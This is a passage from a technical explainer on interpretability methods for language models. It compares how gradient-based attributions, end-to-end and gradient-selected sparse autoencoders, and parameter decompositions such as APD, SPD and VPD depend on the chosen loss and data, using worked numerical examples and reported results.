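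For a model with billions of parameters, a single F(x) would have quintillions of entries, so Matena and Raffel never build one. They work with the gradients that could be used to build it, and compress these with random projections, which approximately preserve dot products. They also scale every F(x) to the same overall magnitude, because otherwise a few atypical inputs with very large matrices would dominate the result.

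One of their experiments is close to a controlled test of how the differentiated quantity affects the components. In a variant of the method that needs less compute, they replaced F(x) with a matrix built from one gradient, that of the log-probability of the model's top prediction. They kept the network (a 360-million-parameter version of the language model SmolLM2), the inputs and the factoring algorithm the same. They then counted the components for which the model made the same prediction on all of the component's 16 highest-weighted inputs.

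| Task | Possible answers | Full Fisher | Single gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 2 | 69.1% | 69.5% |
| Question topic | 10 | 35.7% | 94.7% |
| User's intent | 151 | 22.9% | 87.1% |
| Trivia questions | Whole vocabulary | 27.4% | 85.7% |

With exactly two answers, the full Fisher and the single gradient should agree. The gradients of the two log-probabilities point in opposite directions, so both methods produce the same matrix after scaling. The scaling also cancels the small factor 1 − p that makes gradients vanish on confident predictions. With more answers, the full Fisher includes influences on the alternatives that the single gradient mostly misses, and the single gradient yields components tied to one predicted answer.

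Matena and Raffel were especially interested in components whose top inputs had the same correct label but not the same prediction. Such a component might push the model towards an answer that other influences sometimes override. On the intent task, these made up 20.5 per cent of components when the decomposition used the full Fisher and 1.8 per cent when it used the single gradient. This evidence is indirect, since nobody knows which influences the model combines.

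The single gradient did slightly better on another test. Matena and Raffel changed the model's weights along a component's direction and divided the effect on the component's top inputs by the effect on random inputs. On the trivia questions, this ratio averaged 51 for the single gradient and 45 for the full Fisher, and the single gradient was also slightly ahead on the other three tasks. They suggest that the single gradient tends to pick out influences that dominate the model's top answer, so altering its components would be more disruptive. A researcher looking for those influences might reasonably prefer it, but it would be a poor choice for finding influences that are usually outweighed.

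### Divergence from a reference output

When a loss compares the unaltered model's output with itself, its gradient is zero. Chrisman and colleagues avoid this by comparing the output with something else in Local Loss Landscape Decomposition, their method for finding directions in the weights that matter on only some inputs.

1. Choose an input and, at random, a second input from the same dataset. Run the model on both and keep the second output fixed as the reference.
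2. Measure the divergence between the first output and the reference, and compute its gradient with respect to the weights. Chrisman and colleagues use KL divergence for models that output probabilities and a normalised squared error for their toy models.
3. Multiply the gradient by a learned matrix, which converts it into one number per component. Keep the largest numbers by absolute value, the top 10 per cent across a batch of inputs in their experiments, and set the others to zero.
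4. Multiply the remaining numbers by a second learned matrix to reconstruct the gradient. Adjust both matrices to reduce the reconstruction error, relative to the size of the gradient.

The procedure resembles training an SAE that keeps only the most active latents, except that it reconstructs gradients instead of activations. The columns of the second matrix are the recovered directions in weight space, which Chrisman and colleagues call subnetworks. They restrict the rank of these directions because learning full-rank ones would take a very large amount of compute, and because they expect a mechanism that handles few features to need a lower rank than the whole network.

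The gradient depends on the reference distribution. If the divergence is the sum of r ln(r/p) over all tokens, where r is the reference distribution and p is the model's output, its gradient with respect to the logits is p − r. The next-token loss is the special case in which r gives the actual token a probability of 1. In the two-token example, a reference that gives that token a probability of 0.3 produces a slope of 0.69 along the logit difference, compared with −0.01 for the next-token loss. The estimated effect of the feature is then fairly accurate even though the model is confident, as the table above shows.

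Chrisman and colleagues considered three possible reference outputs. A uniform output doesn't reflect the distribution of real outputs and, in their view, would bias the method towards subnetworks that affect unusually high or low output values. The average output reflects the data but may blur correlations between output values, and may not resemble any output the model produces. The output of another randomly chosen input keeps those correlations, but makes the gradients noisier and may slow training. They chose the third as the most principled and least biased, but didn't test the choice rigorously. In early prototypes, all three gave reasonable results on toy models.

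This loss also misses some effects, because its gradient is p − r. If a word is very unlikely in both the output and the reference, its entry in the gradient is close to zero, so a feature that raises the probability of "samovar" from one in a million to one in 10,000 would again barely register. The dataset also influences the result through the reference, as well as through the inputs. When the reference is another sample's output, that sample comes from the same data as the input, so a collection of tax forms would determine both the inputs and the references.

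The toy experiments have known answers to check the method against. On the five-feature network from the previous section, the method recovered directions nearly parallel to the true ones, with a reconstruction error of 19 per cent. Chrisman and colleagues attribute the error to interference between features active on the same input, and they expected less interference in higher dimensions. A network with ten inputs and five hidden units, trained to output mixtures of its inputs, had a reconstruction error of 6.4 per cent. The mixing coefficients read from its ten subnetworks correlated closely with the true ones (r² = 0.92).

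A deeper network that squared each of five inputs was harder to decompose. Its five subnetworks still matched the five inputs, but the error was 32 per cent. This was probably due in part to a setting kept from the other experiments, which used only the top 10 per cent of subnetworks. With five subnetworks, that allows an average of only half a subnetwork per example. With only three subnetworks, the method represented three of the inputs and left out the other two.

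Chrisman and colleagues also split one attention block of a small language model trained on children's stories into 100 subnetworks. Many seemed interpretable, such as one that affected predictions after "Once upon". But the error was 40 per cent, nobody knew the correct decomposition, and they describe their results on real models as mainly qualitative. The experiments support the method's basic mechanism on small networks but provide little evidence about what it leaves out of a language model.

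### A score for one task

A researcher with a specific question can differentiate a score that measures the answer. For example, to study how a model chooses between "is" and "are", they can use the difference between the two words' log-probabilities. This equals the difference between their logits, because the softmax total cancels. Its slope doesn't shrink as the model becomes more confident, which is why the last row of the opening table has no error.

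In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) used such scores to find which SAE latents affect subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They compared pairs of inputs such as "The teacher" and "The teachers". They estimated the effect of replacing a latent's value on the first input with its value on the second by multiplying the difference between the two values by the gradient of the score. Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every latent.

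They tested the selected latents by mean-ablating everything else except the earliest layers, which tend to handle particular words. Fewer than 100 latents and error terms accounted for most of the model's performance on the task, while it took about 1,500 neurons to account for half. Like the gap between "basketball" and "golf", the score misses features that raise both options equally, such as any that make the model expect a verb.

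*Beyond Input Activations* (Shu, Wu et al., 2025) applies a similar calculation to question answering, in a method called GradSAE. For each latent of an existing SAE, GradSAE multiplies the activation by the gradient of the model's output score for its answer, averages over the tokens of the prompt, and ranks the latents by the result. The paper tests this ranking on Gemma 2 9B Instruct, using questions about short passages that the model had answered correctly. The test sets the top-ranked latents to zero and counts how many answers still match exactly.

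| Latents set to zero | Ranked by activation alone | Ranked by activation times gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.8% correct | 80.5% correct |
| 10 | 91.8% correct | 51.2% correct |
| Half of the active latents | 53.4% correct | 30.6% correct |

The latents ranked highest by gradient mattered more than those ranked highest by activation, which is roughly what one would expect, since attribution estimates the effect of ablation. The low overlap between the rankings is more informative. On average, only 18 per cent of the latents in the top half by activation were also in the top half by gradient. The gradient ranking also depended more on the question. For different questions about the same passage, the top halves overlapped by 90 per cent when latents were ranked by activation and by 50 per cent when they were ranked by gradient.

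GradSAE keeps only latents with a positive influence on the answer, so it discards any with a negative influence. It also worked less well for steering than for disruption. When Shu and colleagues replaced a prompt's top latents with those from another question about the same passage, the model gave the other question's exact answer at most 8 per cent of the time, compared with at most 4.6 per cent when they ranked latents by activation.

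### Ranking a dictionary and training one

Both studies use the loss only to rank latents in an existing dictionary. Marks and colleagues trained their SAEs to reconstruct activations sparsely, without reference to verbs. They could switch from verb agreement to another task by computing new gradients, without changing the dictionary.

In the methods of Chrisman and colleagues and of Matena and Raffel, the loss shapes the directions themselves. It also does so in gradient SAEs and end-to-end SAEs, which account for effects on the output when training an activation dictionary. Changing the loss therefore means training again. Matena and Raffel can fit new weights wⱼ(x) for additional inputs without retraining, but the directions remain those learned from the original inputs and loss. Chrisman and colleagues suggest replacing their random pairs with pairs chosen to isolate a behaviour, which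 would require a new decomposition.

This difference matters most for features that the dictionary lacks. Suppose training on general text leaves no latent for chess notation. A researcher can later rank the latents by their effect on chess moves, but the ranking can't include the missing feature. Its effect is left in the remainder, the part of the activations that the dictionary fails to reconstruct.

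A ranking can show that the dictionary is missing something if it includes what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues treat each SAE's reconstruction error as an extra component and compute its attribution alongside those of the latents. These errors made up 1 to 15 per cent of the variance of the activations, but removing them from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its output, severely damaged performance on the agreement tasks. A large attribution for the error shows that the chosen score depends on something outside the dictionary, but doesn't identify it. On inputs that never activate a missing feature, the error's attribution can't show that the feature is missing.

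### Replacing the loss with later activations

A decomposition can also avoid choosing an output score by finding the directions that the next layer uses. *The Local Interaction Basis* (Bushnaq et al., 2024) transforms each layer's activations into new coordinates. It drops directions that are irrelevant to later computation and aligns the rest using the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the next layer's activations with respect to the current layer's. The aim is for each feature in one layer to interact with few features in the next.

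This removes the dependence on a particular token or task, but the result still depends on the data, because the activations and derivatives are both computed on a set of inputs. It can also treat a direction as important because the next layer responds to it, even if that response never affects the output.

In a small network trained on modular addition and in an image classifier, the method found features that interacted more sparsely than those from principal component analysis, which picks the directions of greatest variation. In language models, it didn't substantially improve sparsity or interpretability, and Bushnaq and colleagues concluded that its current form wasn't suitable for them. Superposition may be part of the reason, since a set of coordinates can't have more directions than the layer has dimensions.

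### Where first-order estimates fail

Differentiating a logit difference avoids saturation at the output, but the same problem can occur inside the network. Attention heads, the parts of a language model that move information between tokens, use a softmax to set the weight on each earlier token. Suppose a head splits its weight between two tokens, with 0.999 on "tea", and one feature contributes 8 to the difference between their attention scores. The slope of the weight with respect to that difference is 0.999 × 0.001, so the first-order estimate of the drop from removing the feature is 0.008. The true drop is 0.75, from 0.999 to 0.25. If the head's output matters for the answer, this error affects every loss in this section, since each gradient passes back through the same saturated attention.

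Activation plateaus, flat regions where only a large enough change affects the output, cause a similar error, as in the earlier threshold example. For instance, if an output score depends on a feature's activation t through 1/(1 + exp(−20(t − 0.5))), then at t = 1 the score is almost 1 and the slope is about 0.0009. The gradient estimate of the effect of setting the feature to zero is therefore about 0.0009, while the true effect is almost 1.

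Averaging the gradient over several points between the two values can correct this. With ten evenly spaced points from t = 0 to t = 0.9, the estimate in this example rises to 1.00. Marks and colleagues use a version of this method, called integrated gradients, with ten points. They had found that the first-order estimate was accurate for most components of Pythia-70M but too low in the first layer's feed-forward block and the early residual stream, where averaging significantly improved it. The extra computation grows with the number of points and the depth of the network, which is a reason to expect work on large models to use first-order estimates instead.

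It is harder to judge how often plateaus and saturation mislead decompositions of weights. Chrisman and colleagues find it somewhat surprising that local gradients work as well as they do. In their squaring network, large parameter changes along one subnetwork eventually affected unrelated inputs, but far less than the relevant ones. They suspect that large models have more parameters than they need, which would leave wide regions where the gradient remains a good approximation. They accept that the approximation could fail for some mechanisms.

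Ablation avoids these approximation errors because it measures the actual change in loss, but it can still miss features that duplicate one another. Suppose two features each contribute 4 to a logit difference of 8 in favour of the correct token. Removing either one raises the next-token loss by only 0.018, because the other keeps the prediction confident. Removing both raises it by 0.69. Testing one feature at a time would therefore make both look unimportant.

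## How the training objective changes a dictionary of activations

A new training objective can change an SAE's dictionary even if the network and the text stay the same. Feature B from the earlier worked example is active on 5 per cent of tokens. Suppose its activation on those tokens is 4, it has no effect on the model's output there, and the sparsity penalty λ is 2. If an SAE is trained to reconstruct activations, a latent for B lowers its loss by 9 on each of those tokens. If the SAE is trained only to reproduce the model's output, the latent doesn't reduce the output error but still adds a sparsity penalty whenever it is active. Training will therefore remove the latent, no matter how large the dictionary is.

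Feature D is missing under both objectives. A latent for the rare but influential feature C can lower either loss. The choice of objective matters most for features like B, which are active in the analysis dataset but affect the output only on other inputs.

### Adding attribution to the reconstruction loss

The mildest change keeps the ordinary SAE loss and adds to it. Anthropic's April 2024 proposal for attribution dictionary learning has four terms:

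‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ|fᵢ| + α Σ|fᵢ dᵢ·∇L| + β |(x − x̂)·∇L|

The first two terms are the familiar reconstruction error and sparsity penalty. In the other two, L is the language model's loss. The third term adds up the sizes of the latents' attributions, which favours dictionaries in which few latents matter for any one prediction. The fourth is the size of the reconstruction error's attribution. The constants α and β weight these last two terms.

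Suppose the reconstruction error has length 1 and the gradient has length 0.5. The fourth term is 0.5β if the error points along the gradient and zero if the two are perpendicular. The ordinary reconstruction error is 1 in both cases.

Under the two new terms, a feature with attribution A adds α|A| to the loss if it has its own latent and β|A| if it is left in the error. The terms together therefore favour including influential features only if β is larger than α. The fourth term takes the absolute value after summing over the whole error, so it would not penalise two missing features whose attributions of +0.3 and −0.3 cancel out. Feature B would keep its latent, however, because the first two terms still reward an accurate reconstruction.

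Anthropic's researchers briefly tried this loss on a one-layer transformer. At first glance, the resulting features and those from their normal method seemed "about equally good", but they did not treat this as decisive. A one-layer model is arguably a weak test, because little computation separates its activations from its output. In their notes, the researchers present the idea as an open problem and invite others to investigate it.

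### Training on the model's output

End-to-end SAEs go further and train on the output itself. Braun and colleagues run a model on some text, replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction, and pass the result through the remaining layers. The model's weights stay frozen, so only the SAE changes. They compared three objectives, each combined with the usual sparsity penalty:

- **Local:** the squared error between the activations and their reconstruction, as in an ordinary SAE.
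- **End-to-end:** the KL divergence between the model's outputs with and without the SAE.
- **End-to-end plus downstream:** the same KL divergence, plus the squared error between the activations with and without the SAE at every later layer.

The gradient of the KL divergence doesn't vanish here, because the imperfect reconstruction already changes the output.

The downstream version addresses a weakness of the second objective. Many internal computations could give the same output, so an SAE might learn a latent that exploits a later-layer transformation the network normally uses for another purpose. Penalizing differences at later layers makes this less likely. Braun and colleagues acknowledge that the extra terms may also encourage the SAE to learn features that matter less for the output.

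Their main experiments used the residual stream of GPT-2 small before layer 6. Each SAE started with 46,080 latents and trained on about 410 million tokens (400,000 samples of 1,024 tokens each) from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. They then chose one SAE of each type so that the chosen SAEs raised the model's next-token loss by similar amounts when inserted.

| Training objective | Active latents per token | Alive latents | Rise in next-token loss |
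|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| End-to-end | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| End-to-end plus downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

The end-to-end SAEs preserved the model's predictions about as well as local SAEs with roughly half as many active latents or fewer. When Braun and colleagues compared SAEs with equal numbers of active latents, both end-to-end types raised the loss by less than 45 per cent as much as the local type did. A larger dictionary or twice as much training data didn't noticeably improve the local SAE. The end-to-end types took 2 to 3.5 times as long to train.

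Braun and colleagues call a feature functionally important if it matters for explaining the network's behaviour on the training distribution. This definition depends on the dataset, so a feature that controls the model's behaviour only on some other kind of text counts as unimportant. The evaluation has the same limit, because it used 500 more samples from the training dataset, OpenWebText.

### How to read the alive counts

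The drop from 26,000 alive latents to 15,000 is an imperfect measure of how much the new objectives left out, because a latent counted as alive only if it was active at least once in 500,000 tokens. A latent active on one token in a million has a chance of about exp(−0.5), or 61 per cent, of never being active in a sample of that size, so the count treats many rare latents as dead. The number of latents in use also doesn't show whether they match features of the model, as Shi and colleagues note.

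The ranking also depends on how the SAEs are compared. At layer 6, with a similar number of active latents per token, the end-to-end SAE had 25,000 alive latents and the local one had 21,000. The downstream version still had the fewest, with 15,000.

Even that result is harder to interpret than it seems, because the number of alive latents partly depends on how the training was run. The downstream version had fewer than the pure end-to-end version, although one might expect it to need more because it has to match the later activations as well as the output. Training dynamics may explain the difference. Braun and colleagues found that larger gradients during training went with fewer alive latents, and the average gradient sizes for the three SAEs in the table were 0.12, 0.59 and 3.27. Raising the learning rate also reduced the number of alive latents for every type of SAE and, up to a point,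 did little harm to performance. The effect seemed stronger for the two new types, so they might need even fewer latents than the table shows.

### A direction that the local SAE keeps

Looking for specific differences between the dictionaries is a better way to find out what an objective removes. Braun and colleagues plotted the latents of the local and downstream SAEs on two-dimensional maps that place similar directions close together. One region of the layer 10 map contained 593 latents from the local SAE and only 2 from the downstream SAE.

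These latents shared no obvious theme, but they all pointed away from the direction along which the activations vary most. This is the low-impact direction described earlier, and it almost exactly matches the direction of the very large activations that GPT-2 small produces at the first position of a text. The downstream SAE reproduced the activations' component along this direction almost perfectly at the first position, with a correlation of 0.996 between the original and reconstructed values. At other positions the correlation was only 0.262, whereas the local SAE captured the component accurately.

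The small effect of ablating the component at those other positions suggests that the local SAE used hundreds of latents for something that hardly matters for typical predictions. The component could still matter in unusual cases. If ablating it caused a KL divergence of 1 nat on one token in 10,000, that would contribute only 0.0001 nats to the average of 0.01. Resample ablation replaces each value with one from another text, so it also doesn't test values that ordinary text never produces.

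The loss weights may have made this direction easier to drop. The downstream loss weighted later-layer errors at 2.5 for the SAEs at layers 2 and 6, but at only 0.05 for the SAE at layer 10. Because the residual stream is a running total, a component missing at one layer tends to be missing at the next, and a larger weight would have penalized this more heavily. Braun and colleagues didn't test that explanation for this direction.

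The layer 6 map showed differences that are easier to interpret. One region held 67 local latents and 3 downstream latents, all of which seemed to promote words that start a new sentence or idea. One local latent was active at full stops in technical writing, where "Additionally" or "However" might follow. Another was active at full stops in baking recipes and promoted words such as "Then" and "Afterwards". In another region, the downstream SAE had latents for "by" in many contexts, while the local SAE had separate latents for "stop by", "killed by" and "directed by".

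These examples suggest that the downstream SAE makes fewer fine distinctions, though not everywhere. It had 48 latents in a region where latents mostly responded to the marker between documents, while the local SAE had 2. In a region of apparently similar sentence-opening latents, the downstream SAE had 19 and the local SAE had 8.

### Matching the output by another route

The pure end-to-end SAE produced later-layer activations much further from the original ones than the local SAE did, even though the final predictions were about as good. At layer 6, after the first position, its reconstructions were on average only 31 per cent as long as the original activations, compared with 56 per cent for the downstream version and 92 per cent for the local one. GPT-2 rescales the residual stream before each block uses it, which can compensate for a vector that is too short. An objective that measures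 only the output therefore does little to make the SAE match the original length.

Braun and colleagues also trained pairs of SAEs with different random seeds, which changed both the initial weights and the sample of text. Two local SAEs learned similar features, as did two downstream SAEs, but two pure end-to-end SAEs learned quite different ones. Many dictionaries therefore seem to give nearly the same output, so a low KL divergence can't show that a dictionary contains the features the network uses. Large differences between seeds are a clear warning that it may not, although finding similar features across seeds wouldn't prove that the network uses them.

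Braun and colleagues argue for one interpretation of the smaller dictionaries: local SAEs learn structure in the dataset that isn't especially useful for explaining what the network computes, and the new objectives remove some of it. The low-impact direction at layer 10 is good evidence for this. They also found no loss of interpretability when they used language models to write and score explanations for about 200 latents per SAE. With similar numbers of active latents, the downstream SAEs scored as well as the local ones. At a similar rise in loss, they scored higher in two of the three layers tested.

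A more critical interpretation is that the objective removed features irrelevant to this loss on this text. A latent that distinguishes full stops in recipes from those in manuals may contribute little to the average KL divergence on web pages, but it might contribute a lot on a collection of recipes. Or the SAE may have found a different way to produce the same output, in which case the missing latents could still be ones the network uses. The results on OpenWebText can't rule out either possibility. Comparing the same dictionaries on text from other sources would test the first more directly, and comparing their effects inside the network would help test the second.

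In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) compared end-to-end and local SAEs by adding the directions of individual latents to GPT-2 small's activations before layer 6 and measuring the change in output on about 2 million tokens of OpenWebText. For each test, they chose a latent that was alive but not active in the surrounding text. If end-to-end training finds the directions that matter most for predictions, its latents should have larger effects than those of a local SAE.

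Among SAEs with about 30 active latents per token, the latents of the pure end-to-end SAE had the smallest effect. Local latents also had a larger effect than downstream ones for short perturbations, although the gap narrowed as the perturbations grew. Lee and Heimersheim warn that comparing SAEs with equal numbers of active latents may be unfair, because end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at any given number.

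Their proposed explanation is that end-to-end latents spread more evenly over all possible directions, including ones that real activations seldom take. In a 2024 forum post on the same experiments, Lee goes further, suggesting that end-to-end SAEs lower the KL divergence by "exploiting the space outside the typical activation space". The paper doesn't repeat this suggestion, and Lee says it is unclear how far it applies to the downstream version.

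Lee and Heimersheim also took the difference between an activation and its SAE reconstruction and extended it in the same direction. With local SAEs, the output changed about as much as it did for a comparable random direction. With both end-to-end types, the output changed little at first, but the change rose sharply once the perturbation reached a length of about 50. The average distance between two real activations at this layer is about 82. One interpretation is that end-to-end training pushes its errors into directions that have little effect on the output, but only for changes of limited size. If so, the discarded part could still matter on an input where it was unusually large.

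### Selecting latents by their gradients

Gradient SAEs use the loss in a different place. Olmo and colleagues, who published the method in the Findings of NAACL in 2025, start from an SAE that keeps only the k most active latents on each token. Their version still trains on reconstruction error, but it chooses the k latents with a different score:

TopK(z + βz|W_decᵀ∇L|)

Here z is the list of candidate activations, W_dec is the matrix of latent directions, and ∇L is the gradient of the next-token loss. The multiplication by z is elementwise. The second part of the score is the size of the latent's attribution times a constant β. The chosen latents keep their ordinary activations z, and the rest become zero.

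This selection changes what the dictionary learns because a latent receives no training signal on tokens where it isn't chosen. If β is high, the SAE has to reconstruct each activation from latents with a large estimated effect on the loss, so latents learn mainly from tokens where they have such an effect.

Olmo and colleagues set β to 100,000, but the gradients it multiplies are small. In the samples of latents they report from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, the average size of the gradient along a latent was about 2 to 3 × 10⁻⁵, so the second part of the score was typically two or three times the first. Suppose two latents compete for the last place. One has activation 5 and a gradient of 0.5 × 10⁻⁵, which gives a score of 5 + 2.5 = 7.5. The other has activation 3 and a gradient of 3 × 10⁻⁵, which gives 3 + 9 = 12. The gradient SAE keeps the second latent, whereas an ordinary top-k SAE would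 keep the first because its activation is larger.

If both gradients were a hundred times smaller, the scores would be about 5.03 and 3.09, and the first latent would again score higher. Gradients can be this small when the model confidently predicts the right token, because the gradient of the next-token loss is then close to zero.

The selection also depends on the next token, which the model hasn't seen yet. In the tea example, the gradient along the hot-drink latent is −0.14 if "cup" follows and about +0.55 if "pot" follows. The text and activations up to that point are identical, but the latent's attribution is about four times as large in magnitude in the second case, so it is more likely to be chosen. Whether a latent is active in a gradient SAE therefore depends partly on how well the model predicts the next token, whereas in an ordinary SAE it depends only on the activations.

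Olmo and colleagues compared their method with an ordinary top-k SAE and an end-to-end SAE, using 32 active latents per token.

| SAE | Share of latents that were dead | Median frequency of a latent |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 43% | 0.43% |
| Gradient | 34% | 0.24% |
| End-to-end | 29% | 1.10% |

The gradient SAE used more of its dictionary than the top-k SAE, and its median latent was active on fewer tokens. Fewer of its latents were active on more than 1 per cent of tokens, but more were active on over 10 per cent. The lower median doesn't show that it recovered rare features, because 0.24 per cent is about one token in 420, while feature C is active on one in a million. The first column also gives little information about very rare latents, because Olmo and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it stayed inactive for five consecutive batches of training data.

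The gradient SAE had a similar reconstruction error to the top-k SAE, and inserting it into the model raised the next-token loss slightly less. This advantage held across several sizes of GPT-2. Three people rated the latents without knowing which SAE they came from. They found the gradient and top-k latents similarly interpretable and the end-to-end latents slightly less so.

The largest difference was in steering, which means adding a latent's direction to the activations to change the output. For each latent, Olmo and colleagues identified the tokens that its direction would promote if it acted directly on the output scores. They then added the direction and measured how much the probability of those tokens rose. The average rise was more than five times as large for the gradient SAE as for the top-k SAE, with a smaller increase for other tokens. The most effective latents of both types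 had similar effects, but the gradient SAE did better on average because fewer of its latents failed to affect their associated tokens.

This is good evidence that the selection rule favours latents that affect the output. It doesn't show what the rule removed, because the tests use the same kind of text and the same next-token loss as the training. If the rule removed a latent because it had little effect on that loss, its absence would barely raise the loss in the evaluation. The steering test also favours latents that directly promote particular tokens, so a latent whose effect depends on a rare context might score poorly. Olmo and colleagues say it remains to be seen how far the improvement extends beyond single tokens to more abstract behaviour.

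Li (2026) found in *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* that many latents in ordinary top-k SAEs fall very close to the cutoff for selection. Li examined five pairs of public SAEs, each pair trained on neighbouring layers of a small language model. In 74 to 89 per cent of cases, setting one latent to zero in the earlier layer's SAE changed which latents the later SAE selected. When the selection changed, the latents that entered or left it accounted for an average of 73 to 84 per cent of the squared change in the later SAE's activations.

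Li didn't test gradient SAEs, so applying the result to them is an inference. The gradient term in these SAEs is often larger than the activation and changes with the next token, so it could easily move latents across such a narrow margin. The list of active latents on a token may then partly reflect one noisy gradient. *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports a related problem, in which adding random noise before a top-k cutoff scrambled the selection and ruined the reconstruction.

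However, changes near the cutoff may affect the model less than they affect the SAE. Li also built a method that predicted the switches in selection much more accurately. In a test on subject–verb agreement, it predicted the change in the model's output less accurately than a method that ignored the switches. The latents that entered or left the selection implied a larger change in the activations than actually occurred.

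### Fine-tuning an ordinary SAE

Later work raises doubts about how much of the end-to-end advantage comes from finding better features. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, trained SAEs on reconstruction error for most of their training and added KL divergence only for the last 25 million tokens. The combined loss was

½(‖x − x̂‖² + αKL)

where α changes with every batch so that both parts have the same size. Without this adjustment, one part could be 50 to 1,000 times as large as the other. The short fine-tune removed 20 to 50 per cent of the extra next-token loss that the SAE caused.

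Karvonen compared this short fine-tune with using the combined loss throughout training, on a total of 500 million tokens. On Google's language model Gemma 2 2B, the fine-tune did as well or better when 40, 80 or 160 latents were active per token, and it took about half the time. It did worse with 20 active latents. With 160, training on reconstruction error alone was about as good as end-to-end training. This isn't an exact replication of Braun and colleagues' downstream version, because Karvonen's end-to-end loss includes the reconstruction error at the SAE's own layer, while theirs uses the error at later layers.

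Karvonen also added a rank-2 correction to the weights of a trained SAE and got more than half the benefit of the full fine-tune. This correction can move the latents' directions only within one shared plane, so it can't replace thousands of features individually. Small extra layers placed after the SAE gave about 60 per cent of the benefit, and combining them with the fine-tune added little. Karvonen concludes that SAEs trained on reconstruction error share a common error that is easy to correct. Part of the lower loss of end-to-end SAEs may come from correcting that error, and that part is weak evidence about which features the dictionary contains.

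The dictionaries still differed. Karvonen evaluated the SAEs on SAEBench, a collection of tests for qualities other than reconstruction. One test checks whether changing a few latents can alter one fact about an entity, such as the country a city is in, without altering others, such as the language its people speak. SAEs trained end to end scored notably lower than the alternatives on this and several other tests, even though their next-token loss was comparable. Karvonen suggests the end-to-end SAEs may have found fundamentally different features.

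It isn't clear whether end-to-end or ordinary SAEs find features closer to the network's own. SAEBench gives higher scores to latents that match concepts people recognise, but the network's features may be more entangled than those concepts, so end-to-end SAEs could score lower because they are more faithful. Karvonen also considers whether the lower scores come from having related tokens in each batch, since end-to-end training has to process whole texts in order, while ordinary SAE training shuffles the tokens. A larger batch made little difference to the results of the short fine-tune, but Karvonen left testing this in full end-to-end training to future work.

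The short fine-tune had mixed effects on SAEBench, which depended on how the SAE enforces sparsity. For SAEs with a sparsity penalty, it improved scores on the test of altering one fact at a time, but made it harder to remove an unwanted association by ablating latents. For top-k SAEs, the changes were smaller and, on these two tests, in the opposite direction.

Researchers still judge dictionaries by their effect on the model's output for ordinary text. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (2026) adapts the KL divergence of Braun and colleagues as a measure of quality and computes it on 10,000 held-out tokens of OpenWebText. Using held-out text guards against overfitting, but the sample is too small to test rare features. A feature active on one token in a million has about a 1 per cent chance of appearing even once in 10,000 independent tokens.

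## Parameter decompositions and the part that no input uses

A dictionary of activations can omit a feature if including it wouldn't improve the training objective. Parameter decompositions partly guard against this by splitting a network's weights into components that must add up to the original weights. Every mechanism therefore has to appear somewhere in the sum, even one that no input in the analysis dataset uses. But it doesn't have to appear as a separate component. Its weights may be spread over several components or included in one that does something else.

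Three such methods come from an overlapping group of researchers. They differ mainly in how they decide which components matter on a given input.

### From gradient attributions to ablation

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). Each of its components is a full set of weights, as large as the network itself. Training repeats four steps:

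1. Run the network on an input and compute the gradient of each output with respect to the weights.
2. For each component, take the dot product of its weights with each of these gradients. Square the results, average them over the outputs and take the square root. This is the component's attribution.
3. Add up the k components with the highest attributions, and run the network with only those weights.
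4. Adjust the components so that this partial network reproduces the original output, all the components together sum to the original weights, and the active ones have low rank.

The gradients in step 1 are gradients of the outputs, so the attributions don't depend on a correct answer or a next token. A loss is used only in step 4, to measure the difference between the two outputs. The data affect both the attributions and the comparison of outputs. Like any gradient with respect to a weight, the attribution is zero on an input that sends no signal into the component.

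APD recovered known mechanisms in toy networks. In a network that passes five features through two dimensions, APD's components pointed almost exactly along the true weights but were about 11 per cent too small. Another network computed 100 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues started with 130 components to recover the 100 they wanted, because components often "died" during training, meaning that no input in the training data could activate them.

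The method was hard to scale. Every component took as much memory as the network, the results depended heavily on the choice of k, and step 1 needed one backward pass per output, which would mean tens of thousands of passes for a language model.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) addressed these problems in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (SPD). They also stopped using gradient attributions, which they considered an often poor approximation of a component's true effect. SPD splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices u vᵀ, called subcomponents, and trains a small network to predict the causal importance g of each subcomponent on each input. A subcomponent with g = 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output, while one with g = 1 has to stay at full strength.

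To train these predictions, SPD multiplies each subcomponent by a mask

m = g + (1 − g)r

where r is a random number between 0 and 1. A subcomponent with g = 1 always keeps its full strength, while one with g = 0 may end up at any strength from 0 to 1. The training loss penalizes changes in the output under these masks and also penalizes high values of g. SPD therefore looks for subcomponents of which few are necessary on any one input.

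Random masks expose subcomponents that cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 3 to a logit and another subtracts 3. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a test that removed all supposedly unimportant subcomponents together would not detect them. Random masks usually weaken one more than the other, which changes the output, so both need a high importance.

However, random masks seldom produce the most damaging combination. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) therefore added worst-case masks in adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). While the main training improves the decomposition, a second optimiser adjusts the values of r to do as much damage as possible, measured by the KL divergence between the outputs of the original and masked models. As with end-to-end SAEs, the gradient of this divergence doesn't vanish.

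SPD and VPD thus estimate importance by ablation rather than from gradients. They still use gradients to train the subcomponents and the importance predictor, and VPD also uses them to search for damaging masks.

Ablating in every combination also helps with duplicate mechanisms. In the earlier example, two features each contributed 4 to a logit difference of 8, and removing either one barely raised the loss. If VPD gave both a low importance, the second optimiser could remove both at once and raise the loss substantially, so at least one needs a high importance. The penalty then pushes the other's importance towards zero. A backup mechanism can therefore be active and sufficient on its own, yet still count as unimportant.

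### Present in the sum without being identified

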